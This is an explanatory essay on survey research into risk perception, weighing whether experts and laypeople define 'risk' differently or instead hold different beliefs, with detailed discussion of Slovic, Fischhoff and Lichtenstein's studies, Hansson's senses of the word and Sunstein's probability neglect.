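# Whether experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk" in surveys

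## What risk surveys ask and what "risk" can mean

Risk perception research is the study of how people judge dangers, from smoking and pesticides to nuclear power and artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on questionnaires, which researchers have given to both specialists and the general public since the 1970s. The two groups have often rated the same hazard very differently. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes, for example, a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution and ranked indoor air pollution much lower.

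A gap like that can arise in at least two ways. The public may have believed that radon did less harm than the experts thought. Or both groups may have held much the same beliefs about the harm but meant different things by "risk", with the experts ranking hazards by deaths, for example, and the public by something closer to alarm. Better information might close the gap in the first case, but it would do little in the second, because neither group would have the facts wrong.

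### How a comparative risk survey works

A comparative risk survey asks respondents to rate every hazard on a list using the same scale. A hazard is an activity (such as motorcycling), substance or technology that can cause harm, and is distinct from the risk it carries. The number or category a respondent gives is the hazard's perceived risk. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to this use of "perception", arguing that respondents are reporting attitudes and expectations.

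Fox-Glassman and Weber's *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) replicates a 1978 survey by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues as closely as possible, so it is a good guide to the wording respondents read. The researchers recruited 83 US residents online and gave them the original list of 30 activities and technologies, which includes handguns, vaccinations, skiing and nuclear power. Some respondents rated benefits, while the others rated risks and were told to consider "the risk of dying as a consequence of this activity or technology". The risk raters first put the items in order, then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so that 20 meant twice as risky. The researchers acknowledged in the instructions that the task was "difficult, if not impossible".

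These scores have no unit. The instruction limited the harm to death, but respondents had to decide whether to consider the deaths in an ordinary year, an average over all possible accidents, or a worst case. Nuclear power received a mean score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although, as Fox-Glassman and Weber remark, car crashes kill or injure many more people every year. Respondents could have given those scores because they knew little about reactors or because they were concerned about one very bad accident.

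Surveys like this belong to the psychometric paradigm, a research tradition that measures perceived risk with rating scales and explains it by how people rate other features of the hazards. It began partly as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to infer which risks society accepts from historical data on accidents and benefits. The psychologists asked people directly. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes how respondents judge each hazard's current riskiness, how risky it ought to be, and its benefits. They also estimate the deaths it causes in an average year and would cause in a disastrous one, and judge how serious each of those deaths is compared with a death from another cause. Finally, they rate the hazard on a set of qualitative characteristics, and the researchers look for the properties that best predict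 the risk ratings.

The 1978 survey used nine such characteristics, each rated on a seven-point scale, and Fox-Glassman and Weber kept all nine. Seven of them cover how voluntary the risk is, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far skill or care can avert it, how new it is, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The other two bear most on the dispute about meaning. On the "chronic–catastrophic" scale, respondents rate whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. On the "common–dread" scale, they rate whether people have learned to live with the hazard and can think about it fairly calmly, or dread it at the level of a gut reaction.

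Many of these ratings are correlated. Hazards that people call voluntary also tend to be ones they call controllable and well known. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions usually account for most of the variation. "Dread risk" combines the dread rating with ratings of catastrophe, fatality and (in later studies) lack of control. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. However, factor analysis can only reveal dimensions that the questionnaire covers. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people to judge directly how similar pairs of hazards were. People considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, though its ratings on the researchers' list of characteristics were very different.

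Who fills in the questionnaire also matters. An expert has specialist knowledge of risk or of a hazard. A practitioner works on the hazard that the survey asks about, as a reactor operator does when the question is nuclear power. A layperson is neither. Practitioners are often experts too, but a statistician who compares causes of death may know a great deal about risk without having worked at a reactor. Researchers have drawn the line between experts and laypeople in different places. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) pointed out that the one earlier study of how accurately the two groups judge the size of risks had relied on 15 experts of mixed backgrounds. They used insurance underwriters as their experts and university students as their laypeople. The laypeople in the 1978 survey were members of the League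 of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, so neither lay group was a cross-section of the public.

### Five senses of the word

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates five common technical meanings of "risk". An icy pavement will do to illustrate four of them.

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. "A broken hip is one of the risks of walking to work in January."
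2. The cause of such an event. "That ice outside the library is a risk."
3. The probability of such an event. "The risk of slipping on it is about one in a thousand."
4. The statistical expectation value of such events, which is the severity of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up. "If you count every fall that could happen and how likely each one is, the ice carries a risk of two broken hips a winter."
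5. The fact that someone is deciding under known probabilities. "Roulette is a decision under risk, because the gambler can work out the odds."

The last of these is a technical term in decision theory, where it contrasts with a decision "under uncertainty". In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), Hansson contrasts a roulette player with an explorer entering an unmapped jungle, who can only guess at the chance of a tiger attack and may not know that some of the other dangers exist. In ordinary speech, we would still call the tigers a risk.

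Only probability and expectation value give a number for ranking hazards, and professional risk analysts have adopted expectation value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. It appeals to them partly because expectation values can be added together. In Hansson's example, an operation has a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one, so the total is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. An analyst can do the same for every accident a power station might have and get a single figure for the whole plant.

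The same arithmetic can make a catastrophe look very small. Hansson quotes a 1985 calculation about a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. Multiplying the two gives 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. That figure reflects little of the concern of someone who cares mainly about the possibility of 50,000 deaths.

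Hansson observes that studies of risk perception typically compare respondents' ratings, called "subjective risk", with calculated expectation values, called "objective risk". Expectation value is only one of the five senses of "risk", so a respondent who had another in mind will look mistaken even if all their beliefs are true.

Experts also disagree among themselves about whether "risk" means expectation value. A committee of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, decided that a single set of definitions was unrealistic. Its *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists seven qualitative definitions of risk, beginning with "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". The expected number of deaths in a year appears in a separate list of ways to measure risk, and the committee adds that none of these measures is risk itself. The committee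 thinks expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise". In *Defining Risk*, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984) called the choice of a definition a political act, because it expresses the values of whoever makes it. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* (2005) gives as its first myth the idea that the word must have one well-defined meaning.

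Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that in everyday language "risk" rarely has a numerical meaning. Wulff and Mata (2022), in *On the semantic representation of risk*, asked 1,205 Germans for the first five words that "risk" brought to mind. "Danger" was by far the most common answer, given by 43% of them, but 13% wrote "money". Words for threats made up 38% of all the answers, and a mostly positive group that included "profit" and "fun" made up 30%. Older people gave more negative words than younger people, and women gave more than men.

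Word associations are fairly weak evidence about survey answers, since people asked about the risk of dying from pesticides will rarely think of profit. Neither study compared laypeople with experts. Still, the results make it seem unlikely that the average person calculates an expectation value when they read "risk."

### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

If respondents are not all rating the same thing, some might be rating expected annual fatalities, the average number of deaths a hazard would cause per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If the possible outcomes for a year have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … and kill *n*₁, *n*₂, … people, expected annual fatalities are *p*₁*n*₁ + *p*₂*n*₂ + …. This is expectation value with deaths as the measure of harm. Typical-year deaths are the deaths a hazard causes in an ordinary year, and they can be zero even when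 expected annual fatalities are high.

Besides yearly deaths, "risk" can refer to catastrophic potential, dread or irreversibility. Catastrophic potential is a hazard's capacity to kill many people in a single event. Dread is a rating of how much a hazard evokes gut-level fear rather than calm acceptance. A harm is irreversible if it cannot be undone or recovered from. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so the term is more useful for describing larger losses. Hansson's examples are ecosystems and the atmosphere, whose balance may be impossible to restore after a major disturbance. None of the nine scales in the 1978 survey measures irreversibility. The nearest item that Slovic and colleagues mention is threat to future generations.

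Suppose hazard A kills exactly 100 people every year. Hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. Expected annual fatalities are 100 for both, since 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 for B.

| Quantity | Hazard A | Hazard B | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual fatalities | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Typical-year deaths | 100 | 0 | A |
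| Probability that anyone dies in a given year | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | A |
| Deaths in the worst possible year | 100 | 1,000,000 | B |

A respondent who is given all of these figures and asked which hazard is riskier could honestly answer A, because over 50 years A will kill 5,000 people, while there is a 99.5% chance that B will kill no one. The respondent could also honestly answer B, because only B could wipe out a large city. Someone who thinks in expectation values will call it a tie. Hansson makes a similar point with smaller numbers. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die has the same expectation value as a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die, yet someone can have moral reasons to regard one as more serious than the other.

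More careful wording helps less than one might hope. Suppose the survey specifies the risk of dying, and both hazards threaten everyone equally in a country of 100 million. Each person then has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from A in a given year, and the same chance of dying from B. If the survey instead asks for deaths "in an average year", as psychometric surveys have done, a respondent who takes "average" to mean ordinary will write 0 for B, while one who takes it to mean the arithmetic mean will write 100.

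People can also give the same answer for different reasons, and researchers can't distinguish those reasons if a survey records only ratings. Suppose three respondents all put B first. One knows the figures and is rating catastrophic potential. Another is rating expected annual fatalities but wrongly believes that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, which makes B's expected toll 1,000 a year. The third knows the figures and has no special definition of "risk", but rates B higher because they distrust the company that runs it.

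Each of the three corresponds to an explanation of why experts and the public disagree:

- The different-meanings view, which owes much to Slovic and colleagues' 1979 study *Rating the Risks*, is that experts and laypeople rate different quantities when a survey asks both about "risk".
- The factual-error view is that both groups mean much the same by "risk" and that laypeople misjudge the facts.
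- The attitudes-and-roles view is that both groups judge risk in the same way and differ because of attitudes, trust, values and professional role.

All three assume there is a real difference to explain. Some of it may be a measurement artifact, produced by the question, scale, sample or analysis rather than by what the groups believe. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies that then existed and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic characteristics that are themselves associated with higher or lower risk ratings.

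## The view that experts and laypeople use the word differently

The main evidence for the different-meanings view is *Rating the Risks*, a small study that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1979 and reprinted in 1985. Many of the laypeople they surveyed called nuclear power the riskiest of 30 items, yet laypeople also tended to believe that it killed very few people in an average year. Overestimating yearly deaths can't explain why they ranked it so high, so the psychologists tried to find out what else people were counting.

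### The ratings

The three lay groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students, and 25 members of the Active Club, a group of local business and professional people. The fourth group was the 15 risk assessment experts whose mixed backgrounds Wright and colleagues later pointed out.

Everyone rated the same 30 hazards as in the 1978 survey. The researchers asked about the risk of death and wanted respondents to think broadly about how each hazard kills, for example by counting cyclists and pedestrians hit by drivers among motor vehicle deaths. Respondents used the same scale as before, giving the least risky hazard a 10. According to the instructions, "a rating of 12 indicates that that item is 1.2 times as risky." The researchers urged respondents to cross-check their ratings and keep adjusting them until they believed the numbers were right.

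A scale like this has no upper limit, so one person who writes 10,000 can greatly raise a group's ordinary average. The researchers ranked the hazards by geometric mean, which reduces the effect of such answers. The geometric mean is the average of the scores' logarithms, converted back to the original scale. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while their ordinary average is 505.

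All three lay groups considered motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns highly risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football fairly safe, but they disagreed about other risks. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. Club members also thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the other lay groups did. The students worried more than the others about contraceptives and food preservatives, and less about swimming and mountain climbing.

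The experts ranked nuclear power 20th. They also rated police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than laypeople did, and electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier. X-rays came seventh on the experts' list and 22nd on the League's. Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but the two groups ranked them in opposite order.

Next, the researchers compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 hazards. They found none for food coloring, for example. The quality of the estimates varied. Officials had counted the deaths from commercial aviation and handguns, but the estimates for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants depended on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

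| Group | Correlation between risk ratings and annual deaths | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | .92 | 85% |
| League of Women Voters | .62 | 38% |
| Active Club | .56 | 31% |
| Students | .50 | 25% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's average ratings rose in a perfectly straight line with deaths, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship. The last column shows the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that goes along with variation in deaths.

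In the note reporting these correlations, the researchers don't specify whether they used raw numbers or logarithms. The choice can make a large difference. Motor vehicles killed about 50,000 Americans a year at the time. On a raw scale, the few hazards with tolls of that size would dominate the result, and the difference between a hazard that kills 20 people and one that kills 200 would hardly affect it. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold difference counts equally.

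Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein thought it reasonable to conclude from the .92 correlation that experts saw a technology's risk as "synonymous with" its annual fatalities. They were more cautious about laypeople, whose weaker correlations might mean that they understood "risk" differently, or that they were trying to rate deaths and doing it badly.

### Laypeople's own death estimates

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers asked laypeople to estimate how many people each hazard kills in an average year. They could then compare laypeople's risk ratings with the same people's death estimates. Suppose a student rates commercial flying as very risky only because he thinks crashes kill 20,000 Americans a year. His estimate is far too high, but it fits his rating. If all laypeople were like him, their ratings would closely follow their own estimates, however wrong those were.

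The ratings did not follow the estimates closely. A few years later, Slovic and colleagues wrote of this work that laypeople can estimate annual deaths when asked, and that their estimates are somewhat similar to the technical ones. Their ratings of "risk" differ from both sets of estimates.

Lay estimates of deaths can be "somewhat like" the technical estimates and still contain large errors. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur. People usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they did worst with dramatic events. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide was about as common a cause of death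 as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. They first told some people that motor vehicles kill 50,000 Americans a year, and others that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were correct, but the people who saw the smaller one gave lower estimates for most other causes, in some cases by a factor of five. In another experiment, people who directly estimated the death rate from influenza gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. People who were told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year, and then estimated how many die, gave an average of 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. The two averages differ by a factor of more than 60, so it is hard to treat either one as what people "really" believe about deaths.

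These errors probably explain part of the gap between experts and laypeople, but they don't explain the gap over nuclear power well. If laypeople exaggerate the death toll from dramatic causes, they should exaggerate the toll from reactors, which had received a lot of alarming press coverage. Instead, even people who strongly opposed nuclear power estimated that it caused few deaths in an average year. If they were wrong about its risk, they must have been wrong about something other than the toll in an average year.

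### The disaster multiplier

Respondents next gave a "disaster multiplier" for each hazard, the number by which they would multiply their average-year estimate of deaths if the following year were disastrous. Someone who expected 20 deaths in an average year and gave a multiplier of 5 would therefore expect 100 in a disastrous year.

For most of the 30 hazards, disaster played only a small role. Power mowers injure people one at a time, so it is hard to imagine a year in which they kill a thousand times as many as usual. Nuclear power was very different. The researchers multiplied each respondent's estimate of deaths in an average year by the multiplier that person gave for a disastrous year. By this calculation, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000.

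The researchers contrasted these answers with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts had concluded that the worst credible accident, in the least favorable weather and near the most people, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Assuming 100 operating reactors, they put the odds against an accident of that size in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1. These figures imply 3,300 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.00165 expected deaths per year, or about one every 600 years. This calculation excludes smaller accidents and cancer deaths years later.

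Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that disaster potential explained "much or all" of the discrepancy between nuclear power's risk rating and its estimated deaths. They added that it could explain only part of the ratings across all hazards, because disaster mattered so little for most of the others.

The multipliers are good evidence that laypeople had catastrophes in mind when they thought about nuclear power, but weaker evidence that they defined risk differently. Someone who takes an "average year" to mean an ordinary one can give a low death estimate and still believe expected annual fatalities are high.

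According to Slovic and colleagues, people who opposed nuclear power expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetime and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. Someone who expects one accident every 50 years, with 200,000 deaths each time, believes that nuclear power causes 200,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000 expected deaths per year, but almost none in a typical year. That person could give nuclear power a high risk score while using exactly the definition that the researchers attributed to experts.

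They should not rank nuclear power first, however. Motor vehicles were killing 50,000 people a year, and an accident every 50 years would have to kill 2.5 million people to match that. So a respondent who knew roughly how many people died on the roads and expected a reactor accident to kill a few hundred thousand was probably counting something besides expected deaths if they ranked nuclear power first. A respondent who expected millions of deaths may have been counting only expected deaths. The disaster multiplier can't distinguish between these two respondents because it measures how bad a disastrous year would be, but not how often respondents expected one.

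It also isn't obvious that the laypeople were the ones who had the facts wrong. A review committee concluded in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its error bands, by an amount the committee could not determine. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued in 1976 that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis is much higher than the tiny accident probability the analysis produces. An experiment also supported this sort of worry. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would fail, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

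The contrast with the Reactor Safety Study is therefore partly a disagreement about how dangerous reactors are, and two people who define risk identically can disagree about that. None of this shows that 100,000 deaths was a sensible estimate.

### Dread, and what experts left out

The study's best support for the different-meanings view comes from ratings of the 30 hazards on the nine characteristics, such as dread, voluntariness and newness. The average ratings were quite similar in all four groups, including the experts. Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the undesirable extreme on every characteristic, considering its risks involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They considered both X-rays and non-nuclear electric power more voluntary and familiar, and less catastrophic and dreaded.

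Laypeople's risk ratings went along with some of these judgments. Hazards that they dreaded, and those in which they thought a mishap was likely to be fatal, tended to receive high risk scores. The researchers then combined four predictors for the League members and students:

- their estimates of deaths in an average year
- their disaster multipliers
- their ratings of dread
- their ratings of severity, meaning how likely a mishap is to be fatal

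A weighted sum of the four answers had a correlation of .95 with these groups' risk ratings, so it accounted for about 90% of the variation in ratings between hazards.

The .95 needs some discounting. It describes group averages, in which individual quirks largely cancel out, so it doesn't show that any particular student was adding up four quantities. The researchers also had nine characteristics to choose from and only 30 hazards to fit, which tends to make a formula look more accurate than it is. And a correlation can't establish that dread is part of what people mean by "risk". People may dread a technology because they already think it is risky, in which case the dread rating is closer to a second measurement of that opinion than to a part of it.

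The comparison with the experts is harder to dismiss. Their risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Yet the experts had scored those characteristics much as laypeople had, so they can't have overlooked them. They agreed that nuclear power was unusually dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but ranked it 20th out of 30 for risk. On the different-meanings view, this is because laypeople thought dread belonged in a rating of risk and the experts didn't.

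Experts and laypeople disagreed when the question used the word "risk", but largely agreed when it asked about particular features of the hazards. If laypeople had merely been ill-informed about how reactors, pesticides and handguns kill people, one might expect them to disagree with the experts about those features too. The pattern makes a difference in meaning quite plausible, though the disaster estimates show that the groups also held different beliefs.

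The researchers had asked about deaths, so a layperson who included dread was answering a somewhat different question from the one asked. A defender of the different-meanings view can take this as a sign of how strongly people associate risk with dread, since they included it even when steered toward deaths. People who found it hard to compare deaths from 30 hazards may instead have fallen back on how alarming each one seemed. The ratings would look the same in both cases, but only the first would be well described as a difference in meaning.

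The case for different meanings is also stronger for some hazards than for others. The League ranked X-rays 15 places lower than the experts did. Slovic and colleagues say that people dread diagnostic X-rays less than nuclear power, despite similar risks from radiation, and suggest that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons may explain the difference. But they also say that people often underestimate the risks of X-rays. If so, the League members may have ranked X-rays low because they didn't know that X-rays cause many deaths, which would explain their answer without a second definition of risk. Nuclear power is a much better example for the different-meanings view, and it is the one that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used most.

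### How the claim grew

In 1979, after finding some weak correlations, researchers investigated whether laypeople meant something different by "risk." Over the following decade, this idea became a general explanation of why experts and the public disagree, and then a defense of the public.

*Facts vs. Fears* (1980) comes about halfway through the development of this view, and much of it concerns mistakes in judging risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain that people judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall or imagine it, so attempts to reassure them can backfire. They describe an engineer who argues that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by going through all the improbable ways the radioactivity might escape. Members of the audience may go home thinking that they hadn't realized so many things could go wrong.

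Yet in the same chapter, the three psychologists wrote that public fears of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational". Experts disagreed about the facts, and the public knew that experts had been wrong before, as when they treated enlarged tonsils with radiation or let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range. The psychologists declined to say which side saw nuclear power more accurately overall. Vivid images of disaster could inflate the public's fears, but engineers could just as easily fail to imagine how their systems might break down.

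They also gave a reason to doubt that averages capture what matters about a risk. By one calculation, a single takeoff or landing in an airliner shortens a passenger's life expectancy by an average of 15 minutes, but each passenger either lands safely or dies, almost certainly losing far more than that. Slovic and colleagues mention a study of patients facing surgery for lung cancer, who cared as much about the possibility of dying during the operation as about how much it would add to their life expectancy. Such a patient may understand the average and still want to know about the bad outcome separately.

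A few years later, the claim about meaning was much more direct. Slovic and colleagues wrote that psychometric studies had shown that the concept of risk "means different things to different people". Experts seemed to focus on expected annual mortality, and presumably did so when they considered what to regulate. The higher a hazard scored on the "dread risk" dimension, the riskier laypeople considered it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The researchers suggested that some conflicts over risk might therefore be conflicts between two definitions.

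"Expected annual mortality" is slightly different from the "annual fatalities" of 1979. The difference can matter a great deal for nuclear power, but hardly at all for swimming or motor vehicles, whose death tolls vary little from year to year. The 1979 correlations can't show which measure the experts had in mind, because the two differ much for so few of the 30 hazards.

By then, the group was also arguing that deaths are a poor guide to how much an accident matters to society. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed no one immediately, and they expected it to cause few if any later deaths from cancer, yet it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues proposed that such an accident affects people partly by suggesting that the technology is less well understood than they had thought and that there may be worse to come. A count of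 past deaths would leave out this reason for laypeople's concern. But the reason arguably has more to do with evidence than with the meaning of "risk", since someone who defines risk strictly as expected deaths should also raise their estimate after a near miss.

In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein called laypeople's model of risk "much richer" than that of most technical experts. Slovic brought this argument to a far larger audience in 1987 with *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science*. He accepted that laypeople sometimes lack information about hazards, but argued that their broader idea of risk reflects legitimate concerns that experts' assessments usually leave out. He concluded that experts and the public each had something to contribute, and that officials would fail to communicate about risk if they only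 corrected the public.

That conclusion has practical appeal because it suggests what to discuss with opponents of nuclear power. If they already believe that reactors kill very few people in a normal year, a leaflet with that information is unlikely to change their minds. It would be more useful to discuss how likely a catastrophe is, how many people it might kill, and how much weight a small chance of one deserves. In 1977, by contrast, one opinion analyst blamed the opposition on a "basic lack of knowledge and facts" and called for careful public education.

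Still, the 1987 argument combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that laypeople's ratings reflect more than deaths. The 1979 data support this fairly well, at least for the League members and students, despite the weaknesses that Rowe and Wright found in the early research. The second is that the additional considerations are legitimate, which no correlation could show. A person may rate a hazard as riskier for a reason that seems good, such as its threat to future generations, or for one that does not, such as having seen a frightening film about it. A dread rating could reflect either. The concern about catastrophe might also be a considered value or only a reaction to how the question was asked, and the disaster multiplier was not designed to distinguish the two.

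In a 2016 retrospective in *Environment*, the magazine that had published the original study, Slovic himself wrote that the 1979 paper was too harsh on the public. The paper had started with the mental shortcuts that lead people to misjudge danger, and only afterwards turned to what they might mean by "risk".

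## The views that the meaning is shared and beliefs or attitudes differ

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described one of these mental shortcuts in 1973, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic's group applied the idea to causes of death, and the results became much of the evidence that laypeople have the facts wrong. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked respondents which of two causes of death was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. The question didn't use the word "risk", so a different definition of the word can't explain the wrong answers.

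### What people believe about causes of death

The 41 causes of death ranged from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to all diseases combined. The researchers gave 106 pairs of these causes to 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon. For each pair, respondents picked the more likely cause and wrote down how many times more likely it was.

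Both groups could usually pick the right cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they were bad at judging how many times more. Asthma killed about 900 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 1.5 times. Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was 356 times. Both groups also got some pairs backwards. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

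The students and the League members made much the same mistakes, and their average ratios across the 106 pairs had a correlation of .93. Difficulty with large numbers does not fully explain these mistakes. When the researchers asked other students to compare how often pairs of English words appear in print, they did much better and did not underestimate the large ratios.

In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. The table shows some of the averages (geometric means) for the students who had first learned that motor vehicles kill 50,000 Americans a year.

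| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The estimates cover a much narrower range than the real figures. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' estimates for the two differ by a factor of only 68. The students tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate the rest. Some of this would happen even without any particular misconception about botulism, because people who don't know a number tend to guess a middling one.

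The students underestimated deaths from homicide, giving a figure less than half the real one. But that figure was about twice what one would expect given how much they underestimated other common causes. Their figure for diabetes was about a third of what one would expect on the same basis. People who say that the public "overestimates" dramatic deaths often mean this relative error.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage influenced the students' estimates. They went through the local paper for alternate months of a year, counting the deaths it reported and measuring the space it gave them. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. The students tended to overestimate, in the relative sense, the causes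 that appeared often.

In a follow-up, Barbara Combs and Slovic found similar coverage in two newspapers on opposite coasts. After they adjusted for how common each cause of death really was, people's estimates still correlated at .89 and .85 with the deaths the two papers reported. Slovic and colleagues warned that people's concerns could instead be shaping the coverage, since editors print what readers already care about.

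Later evidence gives little support to the link with the news. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that also measured media coverage and people's estimates. The media gave dramatic causes of death disproportionate coverage in all three countries, but only the American respondents overestimated those causes relative to undramatic ones. The combined data favored the absence of such a bias over its presence by a factor of about seven. People's estimates followed the deaths they could recall among friends, relatives and acquaintances much more closely than they followed the news.

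Pachur compared how people ranked causes of death, so the analysis can't detect the narrow range of their estimates. People can get the order roughly right and still be wrong about the numbers by a factor of 50. A weaker version of the factual-error view therefore remains, in which laypeople have a poor sense of scale but no particular bias toward sensational causes.

Laypeople can also be very confident when they are wrong. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 30% of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned some people that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments and asked them to allow for this, but those warned did no better than people who got no warning.

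This is strong evidence that laypeople hold false beliefs about deaths, but weaker evidence that those beliefs explain why experts and the public disagree about risk. The study included no experts, and experts may use the same shortcuts when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with about half of them missing, and asked how many failures would come under "all other problems". Laypeople barely noticed the gap, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

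A bigger limitation is that the 1978 study left out any cause of death whose toll varied a lot from year to year. This excluded hazards that usually kill nobody but might one day kill thousands. For those hazards, the important question is how likely a bad year is, and the study didn't test how well people judge that.

### Sunstein and the neglect of probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when laypeople's judgments about catastrophes depart from the death counts, they are often picturing the worst outcome and paying little attention to how likely it is, rather than applying a richer set of values. He calls this probability neglect. In *Misfearing* (2006), his reply to critics, he treats it as part of a wider tendency to be afraid where there is little danger and to ignore serious risks. He attributes this to bounded rationality, meaning the limits on how much information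 people can process and how well.

Sunstein has used an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee to illustrate this neglect of probability. People said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. People evidently understood the difference between 1% and 99%, but it hardly affected their answers when the outcome frightened them.

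Suppose a respondent gives a high risk score to hazard B, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. We then tell her that the chance is really 1 in 10 million, which lowers expected annual fatalities from 100 to 0.1. If her score doesn't change, we can't tell from the scores alone whether she is neglecting probability or rating catastrophic potential, which is the same as before because B could still kill a million people.

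The same ambiguity arises in Swedish research. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Lennart Sjöberg (2002), a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that people thinking about risk give most weight to how bad an accident would be, and that its probability matters little once it passes some quite low threshold. He notes that some opponents of nuclear power openly argued this way in the 1970s, finding any risk unacceptable, however small. Sunstein could call that neglect of probability, but it is odd to say that people neglect something they have explicitly decided to set aside.

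Researchers could make progress by showing respondents their own answers. A respondent who sees that she would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of harm as a 99% chance may well want to change one of the figures, which would suggest that she had made a mistake. But if she stands by both figures because she was reporting how bad the outcome could be, she has a different view of what risk is.

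### Margolis and the missing side of the scales

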